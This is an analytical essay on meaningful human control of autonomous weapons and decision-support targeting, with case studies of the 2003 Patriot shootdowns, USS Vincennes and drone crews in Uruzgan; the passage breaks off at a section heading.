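# Human control of autonomous weapons and the alienation of soldiers directed by machines

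## What human control and alienation mean

An autonomous weapon system, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a person to approve. Simple autonomous weapons are decades old. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) counted at least 30 countries with automatic systems that defend ships, vehicles or bases against incoming missiles, rockets and planes. Software that uses machine learning to propose targets is newer.

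Since May 2014 governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. They agree that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force, but Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the agreement goes no further. Many states and campaigners want "meaningful human control", which means that a person must have enough information, time, power and responsibility over an attack for the decision to be theirs. How much is enough is still disputed.

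A related worry is that soldiers who spend a shift approving targets a program has picked still give the order, but the work may no longer feel like their own, or be their own. Social theorists have long called this alienation, which means being cut off from one's work, so that one feels powerless over it and does not recognise it as one's own. Researchers have rarely measured alienation in soldiers directed by machines. The theories of control and alienation are arguments from philosophy, law and sociology, and they need checking against testimony, surveys, experiments and official inquiries.

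### Weapons, advice and the loop

Military writers describe a person's role in an attack by its relation to "the loop", the cycle from sensing to firing. Wood (2026), a philosopher who defends some uses of autonomous weapons, gives the usual meanings. A human is in the loop if they take a direct part in the system's decisions, as when a drone crew fires each missile. A human is on the loop if the system can carry out engagements without input but the human can override it at any time, as when a sailor can switch off a ship's automatic gun. A human is out of the loop (Wood writes "off") if nobody can guide or override the system once it is deployed. Nobody can recall an artillery shell after firing it either, but a shell does not select targets as an autonomous weapon does.

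Decision-support software keeps a person in the loop by design. The US Army's ATLAS, a targeting aid for ground vehicles, gives the crew a list of "objects of interest" to choose from, and its developers want the crew to acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than by hand. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, quotes an Army engineer who compares ATLAS to an extra soldier in the tank. In the magazine *Tank*, she grants that this general type of targeting software is not an autonomous weapon but argues that it marginalizes human agency.

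The technical difference between the two types of system can be small. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from the British disarmament group Article 36, quotes a 2011 British defence ministry note about a drone that searches an area and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step". Terms such as "in the loop" therefore describe a person's position in the system, but not what that person knows or can change.

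### One imagined strike

Suppose a brigade wants to stop rocket fire on a town. American doctrine for targets that appear at short notice divides the work into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. This is one version of the targeting cycle, the steps from finding a possible target to attacking it and assessing the result. With decision-support software the work might divide like this:

| Step | What the software settles | What people settle |
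| --- | --- | --- |
| Set the aim | Nothing | The commander orders the destruction of rocket launchers and forbids strikes near a clinic |
| Find | Out of hours of drone video, it flags one lorry under trees and scores it 87 out of 100 as a launcher | An analyst picks which flags to open; months earlier, engineers picked the training images and the score that triggers a flag |
| Fix | It computes the lorry's position | The analyst judges whether the image fits a launcher |
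| Track | It keeps the camera on the lorry | A pilot can move the drone elsewhere |
| Target | It proposes a munition and estimates the damage | A targeting officer accepts, changes or rejects the proposal |
| Engage | It guides the munition | The officer gives the order and the pilot releases the weapon |
| Assess | It compares images from before and after and marks the target destroyed | The analyst confirms the result or reopens the case |

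The officer has forty seconds. She sees a still image, the score and the damage estimate, but not why the software flagged this lorry. Most of the launchers in the training images happened to stand under trees, so the software has partly learned to detect trees. The officer doesn't know this, though one engineer does. The lorry really is a launcher.

In a variant of this case, the brigade has no analyst or officer to spare, so the commander sends a loitering munition (a drone that circles until its sensors match something to a target type, then dives on it) over ten square kilometres of farmland for one hour. People choose the aim, the area, the hour and the type of target, and the munition carries out every step from find to engage without them.

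### Three accounts of control

The group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in its 2013 paper, which set out three requirements and stressed that there might be more. First, operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why any specific object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that place. Second, a person must start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. These requirements apply to each individual attack. Article 36 does not consider a human who merely sets the parameters of a mission to have sufficient control.

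This strictness comes from the law of war, under which an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. No formula fixes the point where harm becomes excessive. Article 36 concludes that the rule requires a moral judgement by someone who is free to judge otherwise, and that better software would not supply that judgement.

The targeting officer does badly by this standard. She takes a positive action and is accountable, but she cannot learn from a score of 87 why the system flagged the lorry. Her strike is close to the case of a person pressing a button on a computer's instruction, which Article 36 (2015) ruled out in a later briefing. The loitering munition fails outright, especially if it can hit several lorries in its hour. Article 36 holds that control is no longer meaningful when a weapon makes multiple attacks that each need their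 own timely consideration.

Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, started with how people control the weapons that armies already use without controversy. They rejected any definition of human control that would outlaw those weapons. A fighter pilot who fires beyond visual range has seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and processors for information. Since the catapult, soldiers have attacked places they could not see. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, had called for "full contextual and situational awareness" and a means to abort every attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that hardly any weapon since the sling has met that demand.

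Their three conditions are meant to exclude a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb goes on. This person fires every shot but has no meaningful control. Under the conditions, operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Designers must also have built and tested the weapon, and trainers must have prepared the operators, so that control is effective.

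The officer does better by this standard. She has forty seconds, which is longer than the fighter pilot gets, and she may use information from a machine if she weighs it along with other things she knows. She may also rely on colleagues. In a planned air strike, lawyers, staff and commanders choose the target and the pilot delivers the bomb, and each answers for their own part. But this rule divides responsibility only among humans. When the analyst is in a hurry and opens only the flags with high scores, a program does part of the choosing, and it cannot share the responsibility. Horowitz and Scharre would have to rely on their third condition to catch this problem, which would require someone to have tested the software on lorries under trees. They could accept the loitering munition if it had been tested thoroughly and the commander knew enough about the weapon and the farmland when she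 launched it.

Neither account examines how the machine's behaviour relates to the human's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) do so in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, using ideas from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the human and the machine together as the mechanism, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

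The first condition, which they call tracking, requires the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test, modelled on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is whether the system would have behaved differently if the facts had been different. They give the example of a program that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without error, but did so by detecting the snow behind the wolves. It fails the test because it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

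The other condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them accountable for its effects. Responsibility can be traced to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be incapable of control when he crashes and still be responsible, because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive.

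On this account the imagined strike fails both conditions, although it hit a real launcher. The software would also have flagged a timber lorry parked in the same shade, and the officer, with forty seconds and no explanation, would probably have approved the strike. No one person meets the tracing condition, because the engineer knows about the trees but assumes the army checks its targets, while the officer knows she must answer for the strike but overrates the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe almost exactly this split between programmers and commanders, and they regard it as a responsibility gap, in which no one can fairly be held responsible for a harm.

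They are more permissive than Article 36 about the loitering munition. They argue that control does not have to be close in space or time, and that a weapon with a high degree of autonomy could in principle satisfy both conditions, though they doubt that current systems do so on an open battlefield. They also accept the odd consequence that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful control, since the weapon does what she wants. She is a war criminal, and her control makes her guilt possible but does not justify the attack.

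The three accounts differ on when human judgement must happen. Article 36 wants it at each attack. Horowitz and Scharre allow it to come earlier if the person is informed and the weapon tested. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the timing matters less than whether the machine would have responded to the right reasons. Wood objects that definitions like Article 36's are "bans in disguise", because they implicitly require that nobody ever use an autonomous weapon autonomously. He thinks limits set in advance can be control enough.

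Wood also attacks tracking. He imagines a clever thermostat that keeps an office at the temperature its owner likes. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and a visitor with a medical condition suffers. The thermostat did not track the owner's moral reason to keep the room warm, but it was under his control throughout, and the failure is his because he forgot about the visitor. The example is strong, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have a partial answer, because they leave open whose reasons count and admit that this is a moral question. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which rebuilds the theory for AI agents, notes that a system can track near reasons perfectly and still fail to track distant ones. The targeting software might give the officer the launchers she asked for and still go against the commander's wish to spare the farms.

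### Is the phrase too vague to test?

Horowitz and Scharre themselves warned that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase, and that at best it shifts the argument to what counts as meaningful. A year earlier, *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), had pointed out a more basic problem. Speakers had begun to drop Article 36's words "over individual attacks", and it was no longer clear whether they meant control over the weapon, over its critical functions (selecting and attacking targets) or over each attack. The philosophical version did not by itself settle what control requires in practice. *Meaningful human control* (2021), which tries to turn tracking and tracing into guidance for engineers, begins by observing that nobody had yet specified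 the general properties a system needs to satisfy those conditions. Diplomats in Geneva have since moved to "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which is no easier to measure.

One defence of the phrase is that the law of war contains many such terms. The rule against "excessive" harm sets no numerical limit either, but armies and courts still apply it. This defence seems right, though limited. On all three accounts, the person with the light bulb lacks control, so the phrase has some meaning.

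But the three definitions differ on the officer with forty seconds, the case that matters in practice, partly because none of them sets a threshold for how much time or on-screen explanation is enough. A test would need measures that an outsider can observe, such as the time per decision, the information on the screen, how often people reject a recommendation and what happens when they do. None of the definitions includes these measures.

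### Alienation, from the factory to the cockpit

Karl Marx gave the best-known account of alienation in the manuscripts he wrote in Paris in 1844. He argued that the factory worker is cut off from the product, which belongs to someone else; from the activity of working, which someone else directs; from other people; and from the human capacity for free, conscious making. In *Capital* (1867), he argued that a craftsman uses a tool, whereas in the factory the machine makes use of the worker. For Marx, alienation is a fact about the worker's position, so even a cheerful worker can be alienated.

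The theory must be adjusted to fit an army. Soldiers never owned the product of a battle, and they had to obey orders long before computers. But software can take away the discretion that armies do leave to their people, such as an analyst's judgement of an image or a subordinate's freedom under mission command, where superiors set the purpose and limits and the subordinate chooses the means. Soldiers directed by machines should therefore be compared with the same soldiers under an ordinary human chain of command, not with free craftsmen.

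The American sociologist Melvin Seeman made the idea measurable in 1959 by turning it into a set of attitudes that a questionnaire could ask about. He found five meanings in the literature:

- Powerlessness is the expectation that one's own behaviour cannot bring about the outcomes one wants. (The officer thinks the strike will go ahead whatever she does.)
- Meaninglessness is not knowing what to believe, because one does not understand the events one takes part in. She cannot tell what 87 out of 100 means.
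- Normlessness is the expectation that reaching the goal takes conduct that the rules forbid, such as approving targets unread to keep up with the pace.
- Isolation, in Seeman's sense, is setting little value on goals and beliefs that one's society values highly. A soldier might cease to care about what the unit cares about.
- Self-estrangement is doing the work only for rewards that lie outside it.

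A person can experience one of Seeman's five kinds of alienation without the others. A drone pilot may feel powerful and still find the work meaningless, so calling soldiers "alienated" doesn't specify which kind is at issue. Because Seeman, unlike Marx, counts only what a person expects or feels, his definition also leaves out the worker who is cheerful but alienated in Marx's sense.

The best-known military version of the idea dates from 2010, when two Dutch ethicists of technology described the remote drone operator as a "cubicle warrior" and a "marionette" of digitalised warfare. They argued that the screen reduces people to blips, and the operator comes to see them as less than human. As systems improve, the operator's job also shifts from controlling to monitoring. Psychologists had found that people who believe they have little influence over outcomes go along more readily with harmful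 decisions. Abstract imagery, software that gives ethical advice, and speed all further weaken the operator's sense of influence. They concluded that the operator eventually no longer grasps what he is doing, and that we cannot reasonably hold him responsible for it.

The early steps are plausible, though they rest on a few pilots' remarks to a journalist and on research from outside the armed forces. The last step is weaker, because the ethicists themselves say that responsibility depends on what a person should know as well as what they do know. An operator who has let himself forget that the blips are people may still be responsible, like the drunk driver.

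In *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, Schwarz looks for the cause in how people compare themselves with machines. She draws on the German philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote in the 1950s of "Promethean shame", the embarrassment people feel at being inferior to their own products, which can always be improved while the human body cannot. People in this state measure their own worth by the machine's standards of speed and efficiency, and become what Anders called *mitmaschinell*, "co-machinistic". They also hand over their conscience to computers that advise on decisions. Anders called these computers "electronic conscience automatons", which take on responsibility while the human stands aside, relieved. Schwarz concludes that military AI de-skills soldiers as moral agents, because they lose practice in making moral judgements when the system presents every question as one of optimisation. In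 her work on meaningful control, she argues that the human is therefore less the controller of the system than an element inside it.

If she is right, the remedies in the three accounts of control are too shallow, because more information and better training would only make the soldier a better component of the system. But her argument is social theory, and it has to account for soldiers who do not feel inferior to the software and ignore it when they can.

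### Losing control, and feeling that one has

Writers on these subjects often fail to distinguish four claims: that a person has lost control, that she feels she has lost it, that she feels less responsible, and that she is less responsible. The targeting officer's case shows that some of these can be true while others are false.

If the reject button on her screen has stopped working and nobody has noticed, she has lost control without feeling the loss. If the button works but she wrongly believes that someone higher up overrides every rejection, she feels a loss of control that has not happened. In either case she may or may not feel less responsible for the strike, but her actual responsibility depends on what she knew or should have known, what she could have done, and what duties came with her post.

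People can also feel more guilt than their role warrants. In 1959 Anders began corresponding with Claude Eatherly, a former US Air Force pilot who was by then a psychiatric patient. Renic and Schwarz recount in *Crimes of Dispassion* that Eatherly suffered immense guilt over a relatively minor role in the bombing of Hiroshima.

Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. Logs and technical inquiries can show whether a rejection would have stopped the strike, and interviews and questionnaires can show what the officer felt. Only a moral argument or a legal ruling can establish that she is less responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a feeling part of the definition of control. They hold that a system may be outside meaningful control if commanders do not perceive its actions as their own, however strict their legal duty. There is a practical case for this definition, because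 people who feel no ownership take fewer precautions. But anyone who uses it can no longer ask whether losing control causes commanders to stop seeing the system's actions as their own.

Psychologists use the narrower term "sense of agency" for one of these feelings, the feeling of causing one's own actions and their effects. They mostly study it in small laboratory acts such as pressing a key, so a weaker sense of agency in an experiment does not show that a soldier is less responsible for a strike.

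Moral injury is lasting distress from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs. *Drones Risk and Moral Injury* stresses that these beliefs are the killer's own, so a drone operator can suffer the injury from a killing that others consider permissible. *Remote Battlefields Real Wounds* counts behavioural and spiritual harm as part of moral injury, along with psychological harm. The concept is hard to reconcile with the image of the soldier as a marionette, because someone who really felt like a puppet should be spared much of the guilt of killing. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes crews of the armed Reaper drone who have had to keep watching, unable to intervene, while friendly soldiers came under fire. It attributes the harm to "ongoing and active moral engagement".

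Automation bias is following a machine's output when one's own evidence should have led to rejecting it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting an output that one should have accepted. Schwarz's reading of Anders predicts automation bias. Identifying either mistake requires knowing what the right decision was, which is often the hardest thing to find out in war. If the officer approves 98 recommendations out of 100, she may be deferring to the software, or the software may have been right 98 times. Someone has to go back and establish what was in the lorries to tell which, because her approval rate is the same either way.

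## Patriot missile crews in Iraq in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews operating the Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. Each time, the system had reported an incoming missile that did not exist. Investigators later worked out what had been in the sky, whereas nobody could tell whether the machine had been right in the 98 cases the targeting officer approved. Most of the evidence comes from official inquiries, and some from an Army psychologist who studied the crews' work. Because the inquiries were meant to find causes, their published summaries explain much about how control was lost but include almost nothing about what the crews felt.

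### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where the crew watch a screen. The radar follows each object in the air as a "track". Software classifies each track as an aircraft or one of several kinds of missile, based on how the object flies, where it came from and whether it answers a coded radio query known as identification friend or foe (IFF). The crew see this classification as a symbol on the screen.

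In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator is "in the loop" in the first mode and "on the loop" in the second. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes automatic mode as close to all-or-nothing, with few points where an operator can influence an engagement under way. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air defence accidents, puts the time for a veto at a few seconds.

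Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and tracks are easier to confuse. When the Army fielded it in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time for semi-automatic engagements, so crews switched to automatic. Hawley writes that the Army came home "very full of itself". Officials credited Patriot with destroying 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, but Bode and Watts cite a later congressional report that put the true figure below 9 per cent.

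### The Tornado

In 2003, Patriot crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, though they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions.

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado had just begun its descent towards its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's board of inquiry, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the track by IFF and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

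The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show, so the airmen didn't know it wasn't answering queries. The battery could send the encrypted query but had not loaded the codes for the simpler unencrypted one, which all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have told them a friendly aircraft was returning. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was also so broad that a descending Tornado fitted it, because its programmers had drawn on the many types available worldwide and not on the threat from Iraq.

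The board listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the causes, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that a machine was acting alone. It also blamed training, which taught crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system" and gave them little practice at spotting false alarms. If the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. Bode and Watts, citing a book by Paul Scharre, add that the officer who made the decision was a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training.

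US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The command found no negligence and disciplined no one. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed them among the causes.

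The crew had hardly any evidence of their own to set against the symbol, and the one check they made seemed to confirm it. Writers often cite the case as automation bias, but the people who misplaced their trust were mostly those who wrote the criteria and the training. The case is better described as a failure of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, because once the IFF had failed, neither the crew nor the machine would have responded to the fact that the aircraft was a friend.

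### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They had batteries stay in automatic mode but keep their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home he had named American Patriots among his top concerns. Near Karbala a Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile, and the command centre also plotted a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, detected the same threat and judged that it was the target. Central Command's summary, quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), described the operators as "increasingly confident" as the reports agreed. But the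 operators were relying on the same kind of radar and software, so the agreement was weaker evidence than it must have seemed.

The tactical director at the command centre then said, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know about the mode or had forgotten it "in the heat of impending action".

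According to Central Command, the operators mistook White's jet for a missile, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. Hawley says instead that electromagnetic interference had created a false track with nothing behind it. In his account, the Patriot missile switched on its own seeker, looked for a ballistic missile that did not exist, and found the F/A-18. Hawley was writing more than a decade later, but he had led the Army's work on crew vigilance after the shootdowns, and his account explains why anyone saw a missile. The Post noted that the official summary did not explain this.

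Central Command decided against disciplinary action, but Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for failing to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight. The director may have been in what some writers call a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. White's father, an Air Force veteran, told the Post that he did not hold "these young men" responsible.

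### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's whole record in the invasion and judged the missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. They clearly intercepted eight and probably intercepted the ninth, and none of the nine did any damage.

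The board found three main shortfalls. First, the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Second, air defence units shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot operated largely automatically, and its crews were trained to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack but not this war, in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

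If the software wrongly labelled just one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile, the 41,000 sorties would produce about four false alarms. Alongside the nine real missiles, that would make nearly a third of all alarms false. An operator told that the software is right 99.99 per cent of the time would not expect so many. Two of Patriot's eleven actual engagements hit friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, which would need new software, displays and training.

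### Monitoring as a job

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep crews vigilant at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question reached Hawley, who was not surprised by the shootdowns. In 1992 he had written a paper warning the air defence community about automatic mode, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that it had predicted everything. (We have this from Hawley himself, and the Army Research Laboratory only published the paper in 2005. But he was applying a body of research on automation that existed in 1992.)

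Psychologists call the crew's task supervisory control, in which a machine does the work while a person watches and steps in when something goes wrong. Hawley thinks people are very bad at this. Their attention fades when nothing happens for hours, and they stop checking after a long run of correct results. They also lose their feel for the task because they no longer do it by hand, so they are slower to notice when something odd happens and slower to take over. Automation often increases the need for training, because an operator has to know a great deal about how the software classifies tracks to doubt it at the right time.

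After 1991 the Army cut the training that crews received and staffed them with less experienced people. Its own inquiry into the shootdowns criticised the emphasis on "rote drills". Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, and that the official requirement for "positive human control" can in practice mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

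This is de-skilling of the kind Schwarz describes, although the skill is technical first and moral second. It is also alienation in Marx's sense, because the judgement that air defence crews once exercised had moved into software that others wrote. Hawley writes about performance and does not discuss whether the crews felt powerless.

The Army has since accepted that the system is not always right, and it added oversight to the chain of decisions that leads to a launch. Instructors now put trainees through incidents like those of 2003 and teach them to query the system about a classification. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) also lists satellite radio links for battalion command posts and better software for identifying and classifying tracks among the changes. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not substantially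 longer, that the Army still moved people on before they became proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

### USS Vincennes

Even if the crews in Iraq trusted their system too much, more scepticism may not be the answer. The usual counterexample is USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers and missiles. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) presents the case as algorithm aversion. On its reading, Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output.

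The official record supports only part of this. In the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the sensor data were accurate, but that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft, which people had to do. A crew member picked up a military IFF signal and announced an Iranian F-14 fighter. The signal may have come from another aircraft, because the operator had left the query pointed at the airfield. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight.

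The crew did get the airliner's altitude wrong, even though Aegis correctly showed it climbing. In the last half-minute or so before the decision to fire, an operator reported that it was descending, and three others believed the same. The investigators could not explain the mistake. Bode and Watts suggest that the crew may have been confused because Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number, and its old number had passed to a Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier.

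The crew probably misread the computer's answer or never looked at it while fighting a gun battle with Iranian boats, rather than considering it and rejecting it. Captain Rogers had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the aircraft. The chairman defended Rogers's decision to fire as the only prudent one given what Rogers believed at the time, and doubted that the correct altitude would have changed it. However, the frigate USS Sides had the same radar data and no Aegis, and its captain did not fire because the contact was not behaving like a combat aircraft.

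Telling crews to trust the machine more, or less, would have been poor advice in all three cases. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have distrusted the symbol, but without a link to the wider air picture they could have done little except wait, and waiting would have killed them if the missile had been real. In the F/A-18 case, commanders had already built distrust into the procedure, which failed because the director lost track of what the machine would do next. On the Vincennes, trusting the altitude reading would have removed one error, but the crew would still have been guessing what the aircraft was. Each crew needed a way to check the specific output in the time they had. The Vincennes crew had one, because a senior officer could have looked at the altitude again, but the Patriot crew in the Tornado case had none.

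### A standard set by habit

Bode and Watts think such accidents are relevant to the rules for all autonomous weapons. They catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined four that had brought down airliners or friendly aircraft. At least 89 countries' armed forces use air defence systems, and diplomats tend to treat them as unproblematic because a person supervises and can override them. Bode and Watts argue that, over decades of upgrades, designers and armed forces have left that person with a role that is both minimal and impossibly complex. By operating these systems, states have come to accept a lower standard of human control without announcing it, and they could end up endorsing that standard in a treaty that requires "meaningful" control.

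Besides the power to abort, they would require an operator to understand how the system picks targets and where it is weak, to understand the situation, and to be able to question the system's output. If they are right, Horowitz and Scharre were wrong to take existing weapons as their baseline.

The argument is persuasive about Patriot but weaker as a general history. Bode and Watts chose the four systems because they had failed, so the cases are weak evidence of how much control crews usually exercise. In two of the four cases, poor information seems to have mattered more than automation. When Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, for example, the crew had about ten seconds and could not reach their superiors, but Bode and Watts infer that the crew was operating the system manually. They also cite an American law requiring an "affirmative human decision" as though it governed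 Patriot, but the text Hawley quotes covers strategic defences against missiles early in their flight. The Defense Science Board also called for more operator control after 2003, so at least one official body did not accept the lower standard.

After 1988 the Navy spent seven years researching crew performance and redesigned the Aegis displays, but these remedies did not prevent another mistake. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired two missiles at American fighters over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected. The Gettysburg had misidentified the jets as anti-ship cruise missiles, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the incident followed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, and that the Navy's investigators called it entirely avoidable and found that the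 captain had "low situational awareness".

### When there is no time

The argument for fast automated fire is that a missile attack leaves no time for anything slower. Hawley, despite his criticism, accepts this for ballistic missiles. In a mass attack, operators who insisted on supervising every engagement closely would be overwhelmed, and people would die because the operators trusted the system too little. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because permission would often have come too late. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at, and Patriot did not fire again in that war.

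In June 2025 Iran attacked Al Udeid, the large American air base in Qatar. A Qatari general quoted by Janes said that air defences stopped 18 of 19 missiles and that the other caused no losses. About 44 American soldiers in two Patriot batteries operated alongside Qatari crews in the defence, and the oldest American was 28, according to TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History Launched Defending Al Udeid*.

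Lack of time is a sound defence when the target is a ballistic missile, but it does not excuse decisions made well before a launch. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had to decide quickly. Nobody was short of time when programmers set the missile criteria, when planners routed aircraft without regard to the Patriots' arcs of fire, or when the battery went into action without its communications equipment. Conditions at Al Udeid were also far closer to those the automatic mode was built for than conditions in Iraq, where Patriots sat beneath the return routes of a busy air campaign. At Al Udeid, commanders expected the attack, most people had left the base, and satellite images showed that aircraft had gone too.

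## American drone crews and the video feed

Patriot crews had a minute or less to decide whether to fire, but crews of the Predator drone and its larger successor, the Reaper, can watch the same people for hours. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Indispensable Weapon*, a commander of the drone wing at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada says, "Time is not our enemy. We own time." On 21 February 2010, a Predator crew at Creech watched three vehicles carrying only civilians in the Afghan province of Uruzgan for about three and a half hours before American helicopters destroyed the vehicles.

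People spotted the vehicles, interpreted the video and gave the order; no software chose the target. The case therefore shows how control can fail even when humans have time and make every decision themselves. It is also unusually well documented. Major General Timothy McHale's investigation for the US command in Afghanistan produced some 2,000 pages, including 57 interviews. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) contains the official record of what the crew said in the cockpit and over the radio. The evidence on how such work affects crews is weaker and comes mostly from surveys.

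### Who orders, who interprets and who fires

A team at an airfield near the war launches a Predator and lands it about a day later. According to U.S. Air Forces Central, the team hands control to a crew in Nevada for the time in between. The pilot in Nevada flies the aircraft and is formally responsible for any attack, while a sensor operator aims the cameras. A mission intelligence coordinator handles messages in mIRC, a text chat program that links the crew to analysts and headquarters. When the drone supports troops on the ground, the ground force commander decides whether to attack and talks to the crew through an air controller at his side.

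On the night of the Uruzgan strike the work was divided like this:

| People | Place | Part in the strike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ground force commander, an Army captain | Khod, a village in Uruzgan | Ordered the strike without being able to see the vehicles |
| Air controller | Beside the captain | Spoke by radio to the drone and helicopter crews |
| Predator crew | Creech, Nevada | Watched the vehicles and reported to the controller |
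| Video analysts, known as screeners | Hurlburt Field, Florida | Watched the same video and typed their findings to the Predator crew |
| Special forces command posts | Kandahar and Bagram, Afghanistan | Watched the same video and could advise the captain or step in |
| Two Kiowa helicopter crews | Above the road | Fired |

The Air Force needed about 168 people to keep one Predator aloft for 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011), and it didn't have enough. It filled many of the gaps with contractors. The chief screener that night was a civilian employee of the company SAIC, in charge of six enlisted analysts who read the video. She condensed what they saw into minute-by-minute reports for the Predator crew, and the pilot decided what to tell the controller. The captain who gave the order had the poorest view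 of the vehicles, and neither the screener nor her analysts could speak to him.

### Three vehicles in Uruzgan

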